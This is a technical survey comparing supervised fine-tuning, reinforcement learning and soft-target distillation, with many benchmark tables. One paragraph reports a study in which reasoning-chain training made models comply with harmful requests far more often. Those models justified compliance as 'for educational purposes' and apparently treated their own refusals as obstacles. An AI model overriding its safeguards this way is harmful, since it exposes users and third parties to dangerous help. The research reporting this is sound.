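The 7,500 problems in that study may have been too few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, trained nine instruction-tuned models on between 8,000 and 220,000 long chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1. With 8,000 examples, models of all sizes wrote longer answers and got worse at maths. Gemma-3-1B kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell from 50% to 45%.

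More data reversed the decline for some models. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its starting score with 16,000 examples, and Qwen2.5-1.5B slightly exceeded its own with 32,000. The smallest models had not fully recovered even after 220,000 examples. Qwen2.5-0.5B was at 11%, down from 14%, and Gemma-3-1B was at 15%, down from 24%.

Luo and colleagues attribute the early drop to the models learning to reconsider and double-check, which made answers longer and gave errors more chances to build up. After 8,000 examples, the share of the Qwen models' answers that included such checks had risen from under 5% to about 75%. For the 1.5B and 3B models, these answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. If each step is right 99% of the time and no error gets corrected, a 20-step solution succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step solution 37%.

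One experiment used random arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations so that mathematical knowledge would not affect the results. After training on 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy dropped by 30%. This supports the explanation but does not settle it, because the training could also have made individual steps less reliable. Length alone cannot be the cause, since the larger models later gave long answers that were mostly right.

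Noisy gradients could also account for some of the early damage. The researchers increased the batch size along with the data, from 8 examples per update to 128, so every run had roughly 3,000 to 4,000 updates. This rules out extra updates as the reason for the recovery, but it also means that the smallest data sets had the noisiest gradients, at the same learning rate.

A model that scores poorly after SFT may also still have learned something useful. Qwen2.5-0.5B was still below its starting score after 128,000 examples. When Luo and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, the model's accuracy rose by more than 60% and ended 13% above the baseline. Without prior training on the long chains, the same reinforcement learning improved accuracy only marginally. The model had apparently learned something from the demonstrations that SFT alone did not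 teach it to use reliably.

### When a better teacher makes a worse student

All of these experiments used hard targets, so they don't show whether soft targets would have let the small models learn more. Research on soft distillation suggests that soft targets have a limit too, because as a teacher improves, its student improves up to a point and then gets worse. This effect is known as the capacity gap.

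Researchers first studied the problem of a capacity gap between teacher and student in image classification. Cho and Hariharan (2019) found that stopping the teacher's training early reduced the problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues (2020) instead distilled in stages, through models of intermediate size. For language models, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size.

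Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, concluded that size is the wrong measure. They pretrained students on teachers' full distributions, with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. A teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss on real text. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

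Here $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the losses of student and teacher, $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on text, $N_S$ is its parameter count and $D_S$ the number of tokens it trains on. The other symbols are positive constants. A better teacher lowers the first term, $L_T$, but raises the rest of the formula, which measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. For a weak student, the increase eventually exceeds the decrease as the teacher improves, and the student's loss rises.

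Unlike the deeper image classifiers of Menon and colleagues, whose probabilities had got worse, these teachers have better probabilities and the student still suffers.

Busbridge and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain how that can happen. In a small version, the target has four independent parts, each of size 1, and the student can represent only the first two. The teacher can represent more, but the squares of its values can add up to at most 2, so a teacher that covers all four parts has to shrink each to about 0.71.

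| Parts the teacher covers | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 1.47 |

The best teacher gives up some accuracy on the parts the student can learn in order to cover parts the student cannot. The student copies the teacher's shrunken values, so it loses accuracy without gaining the extra coverage. Busbridge and colleagues believe the same principle applies to neural networks, but the proof covers only the simple case.

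They also found that, given enough data, ordinary training reaches the best solution possible for a student of a given size, while distillation reaches it only with an ideally matched teacher. Soft targets can get a student closer to that solution when data are scarce, as they usually are in fine-tuning, but they don't make a better one possible. This evidence comes from pretraining, and the researchers say they cannot be sure that hard distillation follows the same law. Li and colleagues' smallest students learned more from a weaker teacher's text than from a stronger one's, which is consistent with a similar effect.

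### Small models that learned a lot

In January 2025, DeepSeek released a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained by SFT alone on about 800,000 samples, most of them worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. The student solved 28.9% of AIME 2024 problems. Ren and colleagues' slightly larger model solved only 5.0% after training on long chains with the same kind of hard target, so a small model trained on hard targets does not always fail.

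The amount of data is one likely reason. DeepSeek used about 39 times as many examples as Ren and colleagues, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that a model of this size needs tens of thousands of examples to recover its original performance. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 33.5, about 10 points lower than with short chains, when Li and colleagues trained it on solutions that a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model wrote for their 7,500 problems.

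Another factor is the starting model, since DeepSeek began with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. This maths model gained 23 points from ten examples in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and its instruction-tuned version coped better with long chains in Li and colleagues' experiment, so it may already have had much of the skill. Nobody has shown how much each factor contributed. That would require training the general and the maths model on the same 800,000 samples and on small subsets of them. DeepSeek's 1.5B student still showed the usual symptom, as Ren and colleagues note that it tends to write longer answers than the 7B and 14B students.

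Jing and colleagues found the opposite of the expected effect of size. On the same mixed data, SFT raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's overall score from 50.8 to 53.5 but lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's from 62.9 to 59.5. However, only the smaller model had already been instruction-tuned. The larger model also started with a higher score, so its score had further to fall.

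## When training on hard targets transfers to new tasks

The last step of the claim is that a model trained on hard targets fails when the format or the rules change. The best-known evidence comes from comparisons between SFT and reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In later experiments, models trained on hard targets with different data or for longer showed much of the transfer that had been missing.

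### The case that SFT memorises

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that reads text and images. At 11 billion parameters, it is slightly above the usual limit for a small model. One of their tasks was the card game in which the values of the jack, queen and king change at test time. The other was finding a route through city streets from written directions. During training the model chose its moves from compass directions such as "north" and "southwest", and in the test it had to use relative directions such as "left" and "slightly right".

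Both methods started from the same model, which had already been through some SFT, and used the same amount of computation. The table gives percentage scores under the changed rules. The navigation scores are the percentage of individual moves that were correct.

| Task | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
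| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The same pattern appeared when the pictures changed but the rules did not. After training on black cards, the RL model's score on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2%, while the SFT model's fell to 13.7%. SFT also made the model worse at recognising the cards in the images. Chu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the reasoning tokens, which greatly outnumber the tokens that name the cards.

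The fall to 1.3% in navigation is harder to interpret, because picking moves at random would score higher. A model that still answered "north" when the test required "left" would get almost every answer wrong, even if it could find the correct route.

RL's gains in the card game were small and depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from the scoring program. RL added 6.0 points under the changed rule when the model had ten attempts, but only 0.5 when it had one.

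RL also needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original Llama model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the program could not extract an answer to score. A short period of SFT fixed the output format. But if too much SFT had overfitted the model to the old rule, RL could not restore its performance under the new one.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast with ordinary maths problems in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Models trained on maths with RL also improved at other subjects and at tasks that involve little reasoning. Models trained on maths with SFT often got worse at the tasks that involve little reasoning, and their output distributions moved further from the starting model's. However, the SFT models learned from answers by Qwen3-32B and the RL models from their own,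 so the two groups differed in the source of their training text as well as in the training objective.

### The inverse-probability argument

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, trace the problem to the SFT loss itself. RL follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is a response that the model wrote and $r$ is its reward. SFT follows the gradient of the log probability of one demonstrated response, $y^*$. Multiplying and dividing by the model's own probability puts this into the same form:

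$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^*\mid x) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the response matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. SFT is therefore equivalent to RL in which the demonstration gets a reward of one divided by its probability under the model, and every other response gets zero, even if it is correct. The reward is 2 for a demonstration that the model would write half the time, and a million for one that it would write once in a million attempts. On this view, SFT pushes the model hardest towards the text it is least likely to write, which encourages it to fit individual examples.

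Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the model's probability to cancel the division. Whole responses have extremely small probabilities, so DFT does this for each token:

$$L_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \operatorname{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of the demonstrated token at position $t$, and $\operatorname{sg}$ means that training treats the weight as a constant. The gradient on the demonstrated token's logit changes from $p-1$ to $p(p-1)$. For a token with probability 0.5, it shrinks from −0.50 to −0.25, and for one with probability 0.01, it shrinks from −0.99 to about −0.01. DFT therefore gives very little gradient to the tokens that get the largest gradients in ordinary SFT. The ProFit method of Liu and colleagues is similar but skips these tokens entirely.

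The identity is exact, but inverse-probability weighting cannot be enough on its own to make a model memorise. The identity also holds for pretraining, which uses the same loss on ordinary text and produces models that generalise widely. SFT never samples from the model, so the huge rewards never occur as separate events, and no entry in the logit gradient is larger than 1. The weighting may do more harm in fine-tuning, where the dataset is small and examples are repeated.

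Some of DFT's benefit may also come from ignoring flaws in the demonstrations. Ren and colleagues point out that the DFT experiments used maths solutions of uneven quality. If a solution skips steps, a capable model may rightly give the next token a low probability, and a method that ignores such tokens would protect the model from bad examples.

A model that knows little about the task also gives low probabilities to tokens it needs to learn. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compares training objectives across models of different ability. Since $p\,\nabla\log p = \nabla p$, DFT amounts to maximising the probability of each demonstrated token instead of its logarithm. Objectives of this kind worked better than the ordinary loss when the model was already strong in the subject, but worse when the model was weak. For models in between, neither was consistently better.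 A small model that lacks the demonstrated skill is closer to the weak end, so DFT may suit it badly.

### A prompt that never changes

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, examined whether the prompts were the cause. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples of the card game and, separately, on 3,981 moves from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts always used "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves, but a test prompt might use 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead.

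After training on bare answers, both models solved more than 90% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none in which the moves were renamed as numbers. To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" version of the test, in which the prompt still asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the original words. Qwen scored 93% on this version and Llama 90%. Both models could still solve the puzzles but kept answering with the original words, a clear case of rule carry-over.

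Early in training, most responses did use the new names, so the models had started out able to follow the instruction. But the list of moves was the same in every training example, and a model that ignored it lost nothing. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the four names with random words in each example, and gave the face cards several different sets of values. They also tried adding chains of thought. The targets stayed hard throughout. These are Llama's success rates:

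| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed 1 to 4 | Sokoban, two boxes | Cards, all face cards worth 5 | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Bare answers, varied prompts | 91% | 18% | 64% | 6% | 0% |
| Chains of thought | 43% | 58% | 91% | 86% | 18% |
| Chains of thought, varied prompts | 95% | 58% | 93% | 89% | 23% |
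| RL after brief SFT | 28% | 5% | 87% | 76% | 37% |

Varied prompts resolve the failures on renamed moves, but not on the rule that Chu's group tested in the card game, where the face cards are worth 11, 12 and 13. Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu's group reported, yet varied prompts alone left Llama at 6% and Qwen at 7% on that rule. The new values were larger than any card in training, so the models had to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as read the instruction. Chains of thought raised both models to 86%.

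The comparison with RL is less secure. The chains of thought came from a Qwen3-8B model that had itself been trained with RL on each task, with the wrong answers removed, so the SFT models were learning from RL's results. Llama also did badly with RL on Sokoban, reaching only 43% on puzzles like those in training. The researchers chose the best checkpoint of each run by its average score on these same tests, which somewhat inflates all the figures.

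They also tried penalties that keep the model's parameters or output distribution close to where they started. These penalties worked better than plain training with bare answers, but they helped less than varied prompts when instructions were renamed, and they sometimes slightly lowered performance on the original task.

### Stopping too early

The maths results of Huan and colleagues may also be explained by too little training. Ren and colleagues reproduced them by training Qwen3-14B for one epoch on 20,480 long chains of thought. Maths scores rose sharply, while coding and science gained little and instruction following got worse. When they continued training to eight epochs, scores in the other fields typically fell at first, then recovered and ended above the starting model's.

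Scores were lowest at about the time the answers were longest, when the model often kept exploring approaches that led nowhere. Later, it checked its work more often in its correct answers and reached them in fewer tokens. A researcher who stopped training after one epoch would have seen a model that wrote long answers but had not yet learned when to stop.

One experiment separated repetition from the number of updates. All three runs made 640 updates.

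| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| 20,480 examples, one pass, small batches | 48.0% | 45.4% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| About 2,500 examples, eight passes, small batches | 61.7% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 63.4% |
| 20,480 examples, eight passes, large batches | 66.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% |

Eight passes over an eighth of the data worked better than one pass over all of it, which counts against the argument that repeated hard targets cause poor generalisation. Repetition does push the model towards certainty about each demonstrated token, but here it also improved coding, which was absent from the training data. The model did overfit when trained for 16 epochs at twice the usual learning rate, with no reduction in the rate over time. Scores then fell in most fields, including maths.

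The results also depended heavily on what the demonstrations contained. Ren and colleagues compared four training sets of about 20,000 examples each. Three used the same maths questions: one with long chains of thought, one with only the short final solutions from those responses, and one with human-written solutions that often left out steps. The fourth used Countdown, an arithmetic game like the card game, with long chains of thought. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

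| Training set | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Maths, long chains | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| Maths, short solutions | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Maths, uneven human solutions | 74.8% | 14.0% | 20.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long chains | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

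Training on the uneven solutions lowered every score in the table and nearly halved the coding score. Someone who trained only on them would have concluded that SFT does not generalise. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of quality, because the solutions also had different writers.

The Countdown result is hard to explain as copying, because the game contains no algebra or geometry, yet training on it nearly tripled the score on competition maths. Ren and colleagues argue that the model learned general habits of trying an approach, checking it and backtracking. Qwen3-8B also improved, but by less, from 12.0% to 26.0% on AIME. InternLM2.5-20B, which started out weaker at maths, rose only from 1.7% to 2.3%, so the habits seem to help only a model that already knows enough maths to use them.

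Other researchers doubt that SFT teaches real checking. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, cite an experiment that varied how many of the training examples contained a corrected mistake. Whatever the proportion, the tuned models turned a wrong answer into a right one only 3 to 5% of the time, although they fluently wrote phrases such as "Let me recheck". The researchers attribute this to the loss, in which the decision to revise has little weight because it takes only a few tokens, while a solution takes hundreds. But a model can benefit from such training without correcting its final answers, for instance by dropping a bad approach before it reaches an answer.

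Unwanted behaviour also transferred. Models trained on long chains of reasoning for maths problems complied with harmful requests much more often, while training on short solutions to the same problems had a far smaller effect. The share of responses in which the model justified complying, with phrases such as "for educational purposes", rose from 6.3% before training to 31.0% after training on the short solutions and 67.3% after training on the long chains. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own refusal as an obstacle.

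They also compared SFT with RL on the same maths questions for the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. This does not settle which method is better, because the two used different amounts of computation and the SFT model learned from a stronger model's answers.

### As many answers as reinforcement learning

RL usually trains a model on far more text than SFT does. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B both ways and averaged its scores on 12 tests of general reasoning outside maths. During RL, the model wrote eight answers to each of about 17,000 maths problems, while a typical SFT set has one answer per problem. For SFT, they used answers from the RL-trained version of the same model or from the larger Qwen3-14B.

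| Training | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as RL |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| RL | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

The larger SFT sets had about 138,000 answers, 98,000 of them wrong. Hou and colleagues included the wrong answers to match the data used in RL. These seem to have done no harm, probably because most of their steps were sound. The best share of answers from Qwen3-14B was 30% in the small set and 10% in the large one.

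SFT therefore matched RL, but only by copying a model that RL had already trained. This is good evidence that hard targets can pass on whatever made the RL model general. It does not show that a developer could have skipped RL, because the same number of answers from Qwen3-14B left the model 7 points behind. The mixture's 0.6-point lead over RL is too small to rely on, since it is about one standard error and that estimate leaves out the variation between training runs. With Qwen3-8B, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

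When Hou's group kept the computation constant, scores outside maths fell as they used fewer distinct answers and repeated them for more epochs. Ren's group found that repetition helped, but their extra data was different. They were adding new problems with very long solutions, which take several passes to learn, while Hou's group were adding new solutions to the same problems, so the model saw several ways to solve each one.

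RL has another advantage that can be reproduced in SFT by filtering the data. GRPO, a common RL method, rewards each answer according to how it compares with the model's other answers to the same problem. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the problem has no effect on training, so the model learns only from problems it sometimes solves. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in vision-language models to this effect, and proposes filtering SFT data to achieve the same result. Similarly, Hou and colleagues found that dropping the problems RL never solved improved general reasoning, even though it left fewer examples.

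### Scores below guessing

Some of the detailed scores for the smaller SFT sets are too low to make sense as measures of knowledge. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should get about 10% right, but the model tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, and two of the mixtures scored about as low. The last column below averages the published scores on the ten tests other than MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+.

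| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | MMLU-Pro+ | Other ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.2 | 21.0 | 37.5 |
| RL | 45.7 | 31.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | 19.4 | 13.8 | 43.2 |
| SFT on 70% RL model, 30% Qwen3-14B | 21.3 | 15.1 | 44.5 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 1.1 | 0.8 | 41.7 |

Even a model that had forgotten everything would score about 10% by naming an option each time, so a score of 1% suggests that the scoring program found no answer in most responses. Hou and colleagues used a common testing program, lm-evaluation-harness. Its documentation, *Concepts & Architecture*, describes filters that can extract an answer from a response before scoring. An adapted copy of the MMLU-Pro settings, posted on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, looks for the words "answer is" followed by a letter, then checks for an exact match. If the original settings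 do the same, a response that ends with the correct letter in a box scores zero.

The training problems had asked for answers in a box, so this looks like a failure of answer format. But the RL model had also practised boxing its answers, and it scored 45.7%. It may still have been able to copy the format of the solved examples in the test prompt (the adapted settings include five), while the SFT models no longer could. Or the models tuned on Qwen3-14B's text may have reasoned at such length that they reached the output limit before naming an option. Reading the raw responses would show which happened, but neither explanation involves a loss of knowledge. Molfese (2025) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* that the usual ways of extracting answers to multiple-choice questions often underestimate what models can do.

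This weakens the study's evidence that RL generalises better than SFT. Across all 12 tests, RL beats SFT trained on the RL model's answers by 5 points and SFT trained on Qwen3-14B's answers by 9. Without the two MMLU-Pro tests, the gaps shrink to 1.5 and 3 points. RL's own rise from 9.2% to 45.7% must also be mostly due to format, since maths problems could hardly have taught the model so much law and biology.

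The benefit of more data is uncertain for the same reason. For the larger sets, Hou and colleagues give averages over the 12 tests. If the MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ scores had risen to the RL model's level, that would account for 3.7 of the 5 points gained by adding more of the RL model's answers. Hou and colleagues think the larger sets help because they cover more of the rare solution methods, which the fine-tuned model then uses elsewhere. But part of their evidence is the number of correct answers on those same two tests, where a correct answer in the wrong format would not count.

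### Which conditions hold for small models

Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters or more, but many developers tune models a quarter of that size.

| Condition for transfer | Smallest model tested | Result at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts vary in whatever may change in use | 7 billion | Models followed renamed instructions, but needed chains of thought for unfamiliar numbers |
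| Demonstrations show the steps, in a task that needs them | 7 billion | Large gains on new card values and harder puzzles |
| Solutions are complete and correct | 8 billion | Better than uneven solutions on most tests |
| Training on long chains lasts several epochs | 1.7 billion | Little recovery, although the 4-billion model did recover |
| The data include many answers per problem, mostly in a style close to the student's own | 7 billion | Matched RL, with doubts about the scoring |

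Only one condition was tested well below 7 billion parameters, and it mostly failed at that size. But the 1.7-billion-parameter model improved in graduate science after training on short maths solutions, which suggests that hard targets can help somewhat outside the training subject in small models too. Part of that gain may come from learning to give a usable answer.

Varied prompts are the most promising condition to try on smaller models. They are very easy to produce and don't lengthen the demonstrations. The skill they protect is also much simpler than competition maths, since the model only has to read which word stands for which move. Lin and colleagues tested only two models, so it is unclear whether a model with 1 billion parameters would learn to read the instruction or would need the fixed names to learn the puzzle at all.

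## When soft targets transfer better, and when they do not

The experiments in the previous section kept the hard target and changed the prompts, the demonstrations or the length of training. In 2026, several groups instead trained the same models on the same text with different targets. Soft targets were more reliable at preserving the model's existing abilities than at teaching new ones, and they sometimes slowed the learning of instructions or facts.

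### A minimum probability for the demonstrated token

The SoFT target of Jing and colleagues, described in the section on output format, stays as close as it can to the starting distribution $\pi_0$ while giving the demonstrated token $y$ at least a minimum probability, the floor. It is a mixture with a weight $a$ on the demonstrated token and $1-a$ on $\pi_0$, so the loss, apart from a constant, also has two parts:

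$$L = -a\,\log p_\theta(y) + (1-a)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,p_\theta)$$

With a floor of 0.7 and a starting probability of 0.1, $a$ is 2/3, so the SFT term has twice the weight of the penalty for leaving the starting distribution. If the starting model already gives the token a probability of 0.9, $a$ is zero and only the penalty remains.

Jing and colleagues set a separate floor for each demonstration. They fix a budget, the share of SFT's initial gradient on the demonstrated tokens that SoFT keeps, and solve for the floor that meets it. Suppose an answer has three tokens with starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.95. SFT's gradients on them have sizes 0.90, 0.40 and 0.05, or 1.35 in total. A floor of 0.7 reduces these to 0.60, 0.10 and 0, or 0.70 in total, which is a budget of about 0.52. The researchers used validation data to choose the budget for each subject, from 0.15 for general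 questions to 0.60 for code in the smallest model.

Two Qwen2.5 models were tuned on 36,000 answers in maths, code, science and general subjects, written by several teachers, and Qwen3-8B was tuned on 8,252 records of agents handling customers, writing code, searching and using tools. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on eight benchmarks, four of which come from sources outside the training data. A task counts as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds.

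| Model and test | Before | SFT | SoFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, overall | 50.76 | 53.46 | 54.17 |
| 7B, overall | 62.91 | 59.46 | 65.88 |
| 8B, overall | 30.11 | 31.58 | 36.93 |
| 8B, tool calling | 40.20 | 21.10 | 41.36 |
| 8B, customer service in new industries | 20.67 | 32.00 | 48.33 |
| 8B, tasks in a computer terminal | 7.33 | 16.00 | 9.33 |

SoFT's lead over SFT at 1.5 billion parameters is too small to rely on. Each method had one training run, and SFT would have come out ahead if it had solved three more of the 250 problems on one programming benchmark. The gaps are much larger at 7 and 8 billion parameters. SFT halved the 8B model's tool-calling score, while SoFT raised it slightly. The customer-service result shows transfer in the strict sense, because the model was trained on shops and airlines and tested on telecoms and banking. SFT also transferred there, but less than SoFT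 did.

On terminal tasks, where the starting model was weakest, SFT more than doubled the score, while SoFT barely raised it. The starting model already gave 87% of the tokens in the terminal demonstrations a probability above 0.9. SoFT put a positive weight on only 9.3% of the demonstration tokens, so at all other positions training just discouraged the model from changing.

SoFT may also do well partly because it changes the model less. At 1.5 billion parameters, it learned less from the demonstrations than any other method. On held-out answers, it raised the probabilities of the demonstrated tokens by 7.2% of the gap between their starting values and 1. DFT, which multiplies the loss by the model's probability for the target token, closed 41.2% of that gap but had a lower overall score. SoFT also moved the model's distribution only about a tenth as far from its starting point as SFT did.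 A smaller learning rate or earlier stopping would also keep a model trained on hard targets close to its starting point. Comparing SoFT with an SFT run that moves the distribution equally far would therefore show how much the shape of the target contributes.

Some hard-target methods did nearly as well as SoFT at one size. PriFT-mass, which selects the training signals that the starting model supports, scored 64.64 at 7 billion parameters, four-fifths of the way from SFT's score to SoFT's. But it scored below SFT at the other two sizes, so SoFT was more dependable.

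### A teacher with the answer in its prompt

Gold-conditioned distillation uses the model as its own teacher. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) give the teacher copy the question, the demonstrated answer and a request to repeat that answer. The student copy gets only the question. Both predict the demonstrated answer token by token, and training moves the student's distribution towards the teacher's at each position. After every update, the teacher's parameters move 1% of the way to the student's.

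A teacher that only has to copy is still not certain of every word. In about 200 training prompts, Zhu and colleagues examined the positions where the teacher gave the demonstrated token a probability of 0.85 or less. Its alternatives there included "mass" for "weight" and "influenced" for "impacted", the kind of paraphrase that a hard target penalises. The teacher gave the demonstrated token an average probability of 0.55 at these positions. After training, the SFT student gave it 0.94 and the student trained with gold-conditioned distillation gave it 0.86. The distilled student therefore kept some of the alternatives but became much more certain than its original teacher.

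In tests on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, gold-conditioned distillation beat SFT by 0.6 to 1.8 points, averaged over tool use and three sets of multiple-choice science questions. The paper calls these new tasks, but the test questions are of the same kind as the training questions, so the scores measure in-distribution learning.

Most of that lead comes from tool use. Averaged over five training runs, the scores were 66.7% against 61.1% for the 3B model, 69.6% against 63.2% for a 4B model and 66.9% against 66.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The runs agree closely, but the test has only 97 questions, so the 5.6-point lead with the 3B model amounts to five or six questions. On the science questions, each method won six comparisons.

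Softness alone did not produce the gain on tool use. With five amounts of label smoothing, the 3B model improved on SFT by at most about three points and sometimes did worse. How the loss measured the gap between teacher and student also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues kept the same text and the same kind of teacher but replaced the forward KL with the reverse KL, which averages over the student's probabilities, accuracy on tool use fell to 55.7%, below SFT's 60.8%.

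Gold-conditioned distillation protected earlier abilities only a little. SFT on tool use lowered the average score on five general benchmarks by 2 to 5 points. Distillation recovered 0.8 points of that loss for Llama and almost none for the 3B model. After training on news questions, distillation's average on the same benchmarks was 1.4 points above SFT's for Llama and 0.3 points below it for the 4B model.

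### Matching a blurred copy of the starting model

A penalty for leaving the starting distribution also resists changes that the demonstrations are supposed to make. Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, reduce this conflict by comparing the two distributions at a high temperature. Their method, Ambient SFT, adds a penalty to the ordinary hard-target loss:

$$L = -\log p_\theta(y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0^{(T)}\,\big\|\,p_\theta^{(T)}\big)$$

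The superscript means both distributions are flattened at temperature $T$, which is 2.5 in most experiments. At $T = 1$, the penalty is ordinary distillation from the starting model. As $T$ approaches infinity, both distributions become uniform and the penalty vanishes, leaving only SFT.

A higher temperature lowers the penalty for changing the most likely token and raises the penalty for losing an unlikely one, as two invented cases show. In the first, the starting model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the demonstrations teach the reverse. The penalty is 1.76 at a temperature of 1 and 0.36 at 2.5. In the second, training cuts a rare token's probability from 1% to one in a million. The penalty is 0.08 at a temperature of 1 and 0.36 at 2.5.

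Daras and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Qwen3 models on about 21,000 instruction-response pairs. Each cell lists the scores before fine-tuning, after SFT and after Ambient SFT.

| Model | MATH | TriviaQA | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.8 / 24.3 / 40.4 | 45.6 / 36.3 / 43.8 | 37.9 / 58.8 / 52.3 |
| 4B | 43.5 / 36.4 / 42.2 | 60.4 / 51.4 / 57.5 | 45.5 / 76.3 / 71.0 |
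| 8B | 48.5 / 38.7 / 53.5 | 70.7 / 65.2 / 69.2 | 56.2 / 77.1 / 71.7 |
| 14B | 51.2 / 42.8 / 58.9 | 77.0 / 71.6 / 75.5 | 68.0 / 78.6 / 78.6 |

SFT made all four models worse at maths and at recalling trivia. Ambient SFT prevented most of the loss in trivia and left three of the four better at maths than before. Across eight tests, its average relative improvement over SFT was 20.3% at 1.7 billion parameters and 8 to 10% at the larger sizes. But averaging relative changes gives a lot of weight to tests with low scores, and MATH alone contributes 8 of the 20.3 points.

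Other ways of keeping the 1.7B model close to its starting point worked nearly as well. Distillation from the starting model at a temperature of 1 improved on SFT by 17.0%, and L2-SP, which keeps the hard target but penalises changes to the parameters, improved on it by 15.3%. Label smoothing made almost no difference (−0.3%). For this model, most of the benefit came from staying close to the starting point, so a developer could have got most of it without soft targets.

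The choice of training method mattered much more when the model had a new skill to learn. Daras and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on 22,000 long chains of thought and tested it on AIME 2024. The starting model scored 10.6. SFT raised this to 39.8 and Ambient SFT to 44.5, but distillation at a temperature of 1 reached only 36.2. The L2-SP penalty, which had been strong enough to prevent forgetting in another experiment, prevented learning in this one and left the model at 9.9. Ambient SFT beat SFT on five of the six tests, by 3.5% on average.

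Ambient SFT should help most when there are few examples, since the starting model then has more to add. The results fit this only roughly, with average gains over SFT of 15.4% on 1% of the instruction data, 3.4% on 10%, and 8.6% on all of it. In a separate experiment that adapted a 1.5-billion-parameter model to new kinds of text, the gain was large for news and Python code, which the starting model already predicted well, and close to zero for scientific papers and product reviews.

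### Following instructions

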